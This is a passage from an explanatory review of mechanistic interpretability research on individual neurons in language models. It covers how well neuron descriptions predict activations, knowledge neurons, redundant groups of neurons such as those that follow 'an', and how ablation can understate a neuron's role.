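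They tested SAE features rather than neurons, so their result doesn't show that a random network has readable neurons. It does suggest that an audit of neurons should also test a copy of the model with random weights. If judges found one main meaning for 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B and for only 5 per cent in the random copy, the count would be strong evidence about what the model had learned. If they found one main meaning for 60 per cent of the random copy's poles, much of the 90 per cent would reflect the text or the judges' ability to find themes.

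### Strong and ordinary activations

Bills and colleagues gave half the weight in their scoring to the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, which are the easiest to describe. When they scored every description on random passages alone, the number of neurons scoring above 0.7 fell from 5,203 to 732, or 0.2 per cent of the model's neurons.

Even a neuron that responds to only one thing would show part of this drop. A neuron that detects French will barely activate on five random passages of English, so the correlation depends on tiny fluctuations that no description mentions. But part of the drop also comes from neurons that respond to one thing when strongly active and to various other things when weakly active, as many neurons did in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL neurons activate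 on all the text their descriptions cover and on no other text, and found high error rates even for the descriptions GPT-4 had scored highest.

One of the tests that Tigges and colleagues used in 2026, writing new text to fit a description, doesn't fully avoid the problem. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a model asked to write text that activates a feature may miss some of the ways the feature can be active. If a description covers only the strongest activations, new text that fits it will probably produce strong activations too, and the test will miss weaker ones.

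Whether weaker activations should count depends partly on how much they affect the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues found that removing weak activations had little effect on average prediction, which suggests that a test on random passages penalises neurons for activity that barely matters. If that also holds for GPT-2 XL, 0.2 per cent is far too low, at least for common text.

### Larger models

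*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examines OPT, a family of open models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so it is easy to tell whether a neuron is on. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Each layer of that model has 36,864 neurons, as many as all the layers of the smallest model combined. If neurons were scarce, one would expect a large model to use nearly all of them.

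Many of the active neurons in the early layers each responded to one or a few tokens, or to short sequences of tokens (n-grams). Voita and colleagues found that the vector such a neuron adds to the residual stream often removes information about the token that triggered it, as well as making some next tokens more likely. Someone who read only the triggering text could correctly label what activates the neuron but would miss this removal.

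Other neurons depended mainly on position. Some were active only within a certain range of positions, almost regardless of the text, much as Karpathy's line-length cell tracked how far the text was into a line. Smaller OPT models had sets of these neurons that together covered the range of positions. Larger models seemed to represent position less explicitly, so this is one readable kind of neuron that became less common as models grew.

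Overall, larger OPT models had more inactive neurons and more neurons that detect particular tokens. Voita and colleagues connect this with the number of concepts per neuron. The early layers mostly handle words and short phrases, which are limited in number, so a large model can give many of them their own neurons. The middle and later layers handle a much wider range of concepts and may still have more concepts than neurons. On this account, the inactive neurons conflict less with the superposition hypothesis than they first seem to, but such crowding isn't normal at every depth.

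The share of neurons that can be read also depends on whether inactive ones are counted. If 70 per cent of a layer's neurons never activate in the sample and people can read all the rest, the readable share is 30 per cent with the inactive neurons included and 100 per cent without them. Some of the inactive neurons may respond to text too rare to appear in the sample.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia models for French, code and other features. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but size affected individual features differently. Some got a dedicated neuron only in larger models, others split into several finer features, and some hardly changed.

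Cammarata also describes splitting, arguing that bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. One of his examples is a neuron for feeling righteous when a cheap purchase turns out to work better than an expensive one. He reports that neurons for such feelings or social cues are among the most common he and his colleagues have found. He also reports that audits of models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, gave results similar to those for Qwen3-32B.

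A neuron that narrow may respond to only one thing, but few people would guess what it is, and a search for a sentiment neuron would miss it. An automated method could also struggle to describe it from five passages. This may help explain why OpenAI found in 2023 that its method worked worse on larger models, which seems to contradict Cammarata. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. Scores can fall because neurons respond to a wider mix of things or because the right description is longer and more specific, and the 2023 results can't show which happened.

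Cammarata's own figures, 70 per cent for GPT-2 XL and 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B, suggest that larger models have cleaner neurons, but they are weak evidence about size. Qwen3-32B is also several years newer, has gated neurons and was trained on different text, and one figure is a share of neurons while the other is a share of poles. It would be much more convincing to audit one model family with the same training data at every size, such as Pythia, using judges who don't know which model each neuron comes from.

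Size by itself probably doesn't make neurons less readable. The OPT results, the average trend in Pythia and Cammarata's audits all suggest that larger models have more specialised neurons, at least in some layers, and the main evidence against this comes from a describer that did poorly on nearly everything. Well over 1.7 per cent of transformer neurons probably have a main meaning a person can state, since human raters found a quick hypothesis for 35 per cent in 2022. Whether the share is nearer 50 or 90 per cent depends on the definition, which researchers haven't agreed on. Karpathy's estimate for his small LSTMs was about 5 per cent, so these counts don't suggest that a typical LSTM neuron was easier to read.

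## Whether neuron readings survive intervention

An accurate description of when a neuron is active isn't enough to determine how it affects the model's output. An MLP neuron affects the prediction only through the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream, and later layers may not use that vector. A neuron could be active in every French passage because its input pattern matches something French words share, yet have an output vector that is too short to matter or points in a direction that later layers barely respond to. It could also have an effect that isn't evident from the label "French", such as making a certain punctuation mark more likely.

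Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that a model doesn't necessarily use the information its coordinates carry. They ranked the 768 coordinates of word representations in a multilingual version of BERT by how much information each carried about grammatical properties, such as number and tense, in nine languages. Two of the rankings came from probes, and the third compared each coordinate's average value across labels, such as singular and plural. They then changed the highest-ranked coordinates and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The third ranking was not the best for selecting coordinates to train probes on, but the model used its top coordinates more than those from the probe-based rankings. These coordinates were in the residual stream, but MLP neurons can also carry information the model doesn't use.

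Most tests of neuron descriptions use only activations. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list ten studies that scored descriptions by how well they predict activations and three that scored them by intervening on the model.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. Roughly 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6 per cent of the model, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the researchers sampled 300 of them. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The researchers also collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description.

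On average, a neuron activated on 64 per cent of the examples that fit its description, and the description fit 50 per cent of the examples that activated the neuron. A higher score from GPT-4 didn't predict a better result. The researchers explain why with the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that it appears in any of the five random passages used for scoring, so the wrong description would almost always get a perfect score.

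Some of the errors suggest a poor description rather than a messy neuron. One neuron labeled "days of the week" didn't respond to days unless they followed the word "on", and it also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Most errors were harder to excuse, because the neuron responded to something coherent but unrelated to its description. The test was also strict because it counted any activation above zero, so a faint response to unrelated text lowered a description's score as much as a strong one.

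For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activations of some neurons with their values from "The year after 2000 is", and checked whether the model answered 2001. They chose the neurons by GPT-4's confidence in a relevant description, by how well their activations correlated with the concept, or at random. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones, and those chosen by correlation did far better. In the first layer, the best-correlated fifth of the neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, but that fifth contains 1,280 neurons. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer as its description implied.

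This is good evidence that GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that single neurons don't matter, because a neuron can match its description and still fail the test. A neuron that detects years is on for both 2000 and 2023, so swapping its values between the two changes almost nothing, even if the model relies on it to recognise that the answer should be a year. Yavuz saw the same pattern with capital cities, where setting the selected neurons to zero did damage but swapping in their values from other questions did not.

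### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues instead selected neurons by their effect on the model's answer. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each of its 36,864 MLP neurons contributed to the probability of "Dublin". They repeated this for several wordings of each fact and kept only neurons that scored high on most of them, which should exclude neurons that respond to a particular phrasing.

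Dai and colleagues selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. They had adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average lay between two and five, so that number is less informative than the results of their interventions. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Changing a similar number of neurons chosen for high activation had almost no effect. The selected neurons were also fairly specific, since facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost none. Dai and colleagues called them knowledge neurons and proposed that they express facts stored in the MLP layers.

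A 29 per cent reduction lowers a probability from 0.60 to 0.43, so the right answer can still be the most likely one. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by rewriting the output vectors of about four neurons. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) accept that the method finds neurons with an effect, but dispute that these neurons store knowledge. They applied the same search to grammar, using sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with the next noun. In BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and neither neuron appeared for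 words of the opposite number.

Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, although the search hadn't included them. This supports reading the neuron as a plural detector. But "scattered" also became less likely, and although it occurs more often with plural nouns, English grammar doesn't require one after it, as "scattered rioting" shows. Niu and colleagues therefore concluded that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", which resemble grammatical categories but follow how often words occur together.

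Editing the selected neurons also rarely changed BERT's choice between a correct and an incorrect form, reversing it in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which this kind of edit produced the intended answer in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Removing one unit from the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied reduced accuracy from 92 to 48 per cent, a much larger effect than the 5.2 per cent in BERT. The difference may be due to the task as much as the architecture. The LSTM had to retain the subject's number across another noun, while in BERT's test the two words that had to agree were next to each other. On its simplest sentences, such as "the boys greet", the LSTM also did well whichever single unit was removed.

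Later work on knowledge neurons found more than one set of neurons for the same fact. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes "degenerate knowledge neurons", pairs of sets of which at least one must be active for the model to get the fact right. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the idea to larger structures, in which several subsets can each express the fact independently. If so, setting one subset to zero might change little even though its neurons carry the fact.

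### Finding groups without choosing a concept

Nobody can test every possible group of neurons, so Shilov and colleagues, at Goodfire, narrowed the search to neurons that repeatedly matter on the same prompts. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron by its estimated influence on the model's most likely next token, ŷ:

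attribution = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

where h is the neuron's activation. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, leaving out the last two layers, where influence was spread over more neurons.

They then built a graph of neurons, linking any two that appear together in these lists unusually often. Raw counts would favour neurons that appear often overall, so they measured how far each count exceeded the number expected if the two neurons appeared independently. For example, two unrelated neurons that each appear for one prompt in 1,000 should appear together about 10 times in ten million prompts, with a standard deviation of about 3. The researchers required an excess of at least 8 standard deviations, so this pair would need about 36 joint appearances to be linked.

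Shilov and colleagues used an algorithm called Leiden community detection to divide the graph into groups with many strong links inside them. They ran it at six different settings for group size and pooled the results, keeping groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that ranked among the most influential for over 20 per cent of prompts.

The links show only that neurons matter on the same prompts, so each group still had to pass three interventions on new prompts. The researchers measured how much an intervention changed the model's prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities p and the new ones q:

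D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)]

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that its probability has fallen to 0.82, and 0.7 means that it has fallen to about 0.50.

- The group is necessary if setting its neurons to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- It is sufficient if setting all the other MLP neurons in the same layers to zero, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
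- The layers are necessary if setting all their MLP neurons to zero, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

Without the last condition, a group could pass the sufficiency test in layers that hardly matter to the prediction. A group could also pass in only some of its layers, as long as it met all three conditions in those layers.

At least one group passed in at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of held-out prompts. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when a single group had to account for at least four layers at once, and to 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. When groups were limited to 16 neurons, the one-layer share was still 6.7 per cent.

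As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and each neuron's frequency the same. In a smaller experiment with groups from one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered about 3 per cent of prompts and the real ones 9.9 per cent. So which neurons are grouped together matters, but the baseline is high enough that some of the 10.3 per cent probably reflects single influential neurons that would pass in almost any group. The baseline used the one-layer criterion, so it can't be subtracted from the figures for four or twelve layers.

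Even a group that passes explains only part of a prediction, because attention and the MLP neurons in all other layers run normally. The group has to reproduce only what the tested layers contribute.

Shilov and colleagues also point out that the method looks only at the last token. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers where they occur and others may add them at the equals sign, and the method would miss the connection. Each run of the algorithm also assigns a neuron to at most one group, even though it may take part in several computations. Pooling six runs allows some overlap but doesn't remove the restriction. The researchers don't know what share of such groups they found, so more than 10.3 per cent of predictions may depend on small groups of neurons.

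Several of the groups have functions similar to those of the LSTM units. One group of nine neurons in the first seven layers detects the plural ending "-s", another of 32 neurons in eight layers closes parentheses, and a third chooses between "is" and "are" after "there". According to labels from a language model, groups for grammar made up 2.9 per cent of the classified groups but 15.3 per cent of the prompts covered by those classified groups, while groups for a topic made up 9.0 per cent of the groups and 3.0 per cent of the prompts. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. They suggest that a dedicated group may be useful for frequent computations with exact answers, such as agreement, though frequent behaviours are also easier for their method to find.

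### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One group of neurons ensures that the word after "an" begins with a vowel sound. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the group it is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues studied six neurons from this group, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14 (counting from 0), on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an".

Setting the six neurons to zero gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four always-on neurons, while setting the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those layers to zero, gave only 0.053. Setting everything except the always-on neurons to zero gave 3.15, less than setting the six alone to zero. Some of the other neurons in these layers may therefore push the prediction in the opposite direction when the six are absent.

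To see how the six neurons contribute individually and together, the researchers tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts that the group had passed. They kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers at zero in every test, except for the always-on ones. The table gives the mean divergence from the model's normal prediction and identifies each neuron by its layer.

| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
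|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 only | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing all six neurons severely disrupts the prediction, but someone who removed them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The layer-14 neuron can largely sustain the prediction alone. The layer-5 and layer-12 neurons together do so even better, so the layer-14 neuron is also replaceable. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

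Voting can hide each neuron's contribution. Suppose a model's score for vowel-initial words, relative to all others, is −4 without the six neurons, and each neuron adds 2. With all six, the score is 8, giving a probability of 0.9997. With five it is 6, for a probability of 0.998, and with three it is 2, for 0.88. With none, the probability is 0.02. Each neuron adds the same amount to the score, but removing the first barely changes the probability because the model was already nearly certain.

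Another group depends heavily on one neuron. Its seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the "Delta" of a file called Delta.exe. Removing a single layer-23 neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, which shows that the other six can't make up for its loss. This test, too, ran with the MLP neurons outside the group set to zero in those layers, so the neuron might be easier to replace in the intact model.

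### The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

In 2023, researchers reported that a single neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large helps predict the word "an". Their prompt mentioned picking a pear from a pear tree and ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a 64 per cent probability of coming next. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made "a" more likely than "an". Restoring this one neuron to its apple-prompt value in the lemon prompt recovered 50 per cent of the original difference in score between "an" and "a", while restoring the whole layer recovered 49 per cent. The neuron's output vector also matches the vector for "an" far better than any other neuron's does. Across about 10 million tokens of varied text, the more active the neuron was, the more often the model predicted "an".

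Comparing the GPT-2 neuron with the six neurons in Llama does not show that the larger model spreads the same job across more neurons, because the jobs differ. The GPT-2 neuron helps the model choose "an", while the Llama group acts once "an" is already in the text and helps choose the next word. The models also differ in size, architecture and training data. The 50 per cent comes from one prompt, which the researchers chose after struggling to find any that made GPT-2 predict "an", while the Llama results come from many prompts.

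Restoring a neuron tests whether it is enough to produce an effect, while removing it tests whether it is necessary. A redundant neuron can be enough without being necessary. In Llama, keeping only the layer-14 neuron reduces the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, so a researcher who tested it by restoration might well have reported a single neuron for vowels. GPT-2's "an" neuron could likewise have substitutes, since several other neurons have output vectors that match "an" fairly well.

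### Redundancy without superposition

Redundancy, in which many neurons do the same job for one concept, can occur with or without superposition. If each of the six "an" neurons responded only to the article "an", all six would be monosemantic, and removing any one of them would still have almost no effect.

Removing a whole group of neurons can help distinguish redundancy from superposition. If the neurons are redundant but each represents only one concept, removing the group should impair only that concept. If they are in superposition, removing it should also impair the other concepts they represent. In Llama, 99.7 per cent of the prompts on which the full "an" group passed the tests end in "an", so these neurons have a narrow role as a group. Individual neurons may still be active and important elsewhere.

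It is less clear why a network would learn redundant neurons. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports something similar for attention layers. When the researchers disabled one layer, another had a larger effect and partly made up for the loss. The paper calls this surprising, because nobody disables layers in normal use, and suggests that the benefit may come during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds such compensation for individual attention heads across ordinary text, but describes it as imperfect and noisy.

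Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like compensation is often an opposing influence that was already present before the ablation. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron subtracts 40 per cent of whatever the first one adds. Together they add 3, so removing the first neuron lowers the score by only 3, even though it contributed 5. The later neuron's contribution rises from −2 to 0 because it has nothing left to subtract, and this rise can be mistaken for compensation.

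To test this, they had four models judge whether statements were true or false. They moved the activation of a key neuron, or pair of neurons, in steps from its normal value towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. If a later neuron switched on only after the loss of the signal, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, for most of the later components they tested, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line:

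E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 at the key neuron's normal value and −1 at the opposite value, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the key neuron. A negative γ means the component opposes the key neuron. Of 81 components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. The proportion of negative values may not be typical, because the researchers had selected components whose output vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

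The same experiment shows that a single neuron can strongly affect a large transformer's verdict. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving one layer-18 neuron its value from the opposite statement removed 52.7 per cent of the model's margin between the right and wrong verdicts. In the other three models, a similar effect required changing a pair of neurons. The average margin still remained positive, and the experiment doesn't establish what else the neuron does outside this task.

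Ablating a single neuron understates its importance when later neurons counteract it or when other neurons redundantly promote the same word. Researchers can detect counteracting neurons by measuring the later neurons before and after the ablation, but they can detect redundancy only by ablating several neurons together. A deep transformer has many opportunities for redundancy because every layer adds to the same residual stream and can push towards the same word. LSTMs can be redundant too, and the sentiment neuron may have been just as replaceable, since nobody disabled it inside its language model.
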